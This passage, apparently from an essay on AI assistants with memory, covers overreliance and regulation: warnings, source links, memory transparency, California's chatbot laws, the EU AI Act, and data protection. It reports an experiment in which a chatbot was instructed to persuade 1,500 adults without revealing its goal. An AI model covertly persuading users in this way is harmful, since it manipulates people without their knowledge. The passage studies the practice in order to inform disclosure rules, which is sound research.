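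Warnings and forcing also take time, and people get used to warnings they see often. If a user gets 1,000 answers a year, a forced 30-second pause for each one would add up to more than eight hours. Pausing only for the 50 answers that concern health, money or legal matters would take 25 minutes, and she would be more likely to take each interruption seriously.

Ibrahim and colleagues discuss gentler measures, such as teaching people how models fail and having models express uncertainty. Expressing uncertainty accurately is hard because models can't yet reliably estimate their own confidence, and because the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones, whether or not they are correct.

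Links to sources make an AI's answers easier to check, but they may reduce overreliance only if checking is quick. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A link to the relevant sentence should therefore work better than a link to a 60-page document.

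An assistant could also link its replies to the notes it used. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* recommends showing which memories influenced a reply and separating what the user said from what the system inferred. If the booking screen had displayed "doesn't mind a short connection in Madrid", the traveller might have remembered to account for her crutches. This is one of the more promising ideas here because it would keep all the benefits of memory and take her a few seconds, but it still needs testing.

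A reminder to ask a friend or a doctor would be just as easy to add. Unlike a link to a note, it would also address the problem that the assistant has heard only the user's side of a story. But if the same reminder followed every answer, people would soon stop reading it.

### What the law can add

Some recent chatbot laws focus on children. On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The bills signed that day also limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

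Session limits address dependence by reducing how much people use the assistant, regardless of what it remembers. This may be sensible if memory increases attachment mainly by bringing people back more often. A company that determines users' ages to apply such limits may need to collect more information about them, which reduces their privacy.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether this disclosure protects people from persuasion. In their experiment, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them without revealing that goal.

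The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. The label added no new information, since at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, and their opinions moved by only 6.3 points.

The chatbot had no memory of its users, but the result suggests that a useful notice about memory would disclose both the purpose and the method of personalization. An example is "This shop paid us, and we chose the offer because you mentioned back pain." The notice "This answer is personalized" would probably achieve little, because users of assistants with memory already expect personalization.

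Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to a European law that already requires similar disclosure for political advertising. Advertisers must name the sponsor and, if they use personal data to choose who sees an advert, explain the main criteria. The law doesn't cover chatbots. A rule for chatbots would also need inspections, because a company could give a false purpose. It would also disadvantage honest persuaders, since participants who saw the instructions thought less of the campaign and wanted stronger penalties for it.

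Data protection law comes closest to regulating memory directly. European and Californian law gives people a right to have their personal data deleted. In draft guidance that Jarin and colleagues quote, the UK's data regulator warns that removing data from a trained model may require companies to retrain or delete the whole model. Memories stored as notes outside the model should be easier to erase, but a company still has to find every copy and summary of the fact it is deleting.

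European law also gives extra protection to certain kinds of data, such as health, religion and sexual orientation. The cases Xu and colleagues collected show that people care about more than these. Shame, loneliness and low self-esteem get the extra protection only if they reveal something in a protected category, such as an illness, yet they may be what a manipulator would look for.

A right to correct or delete information is also of little use to people who can't see that information. The bank customer can dispute a wrong figure for her income if it appears on her assistant's memory page. If the assistant has inferred that she is careless with money and the page doesn't show this, she has no reason to object, even if the inference affects the advice she gets about the loan.
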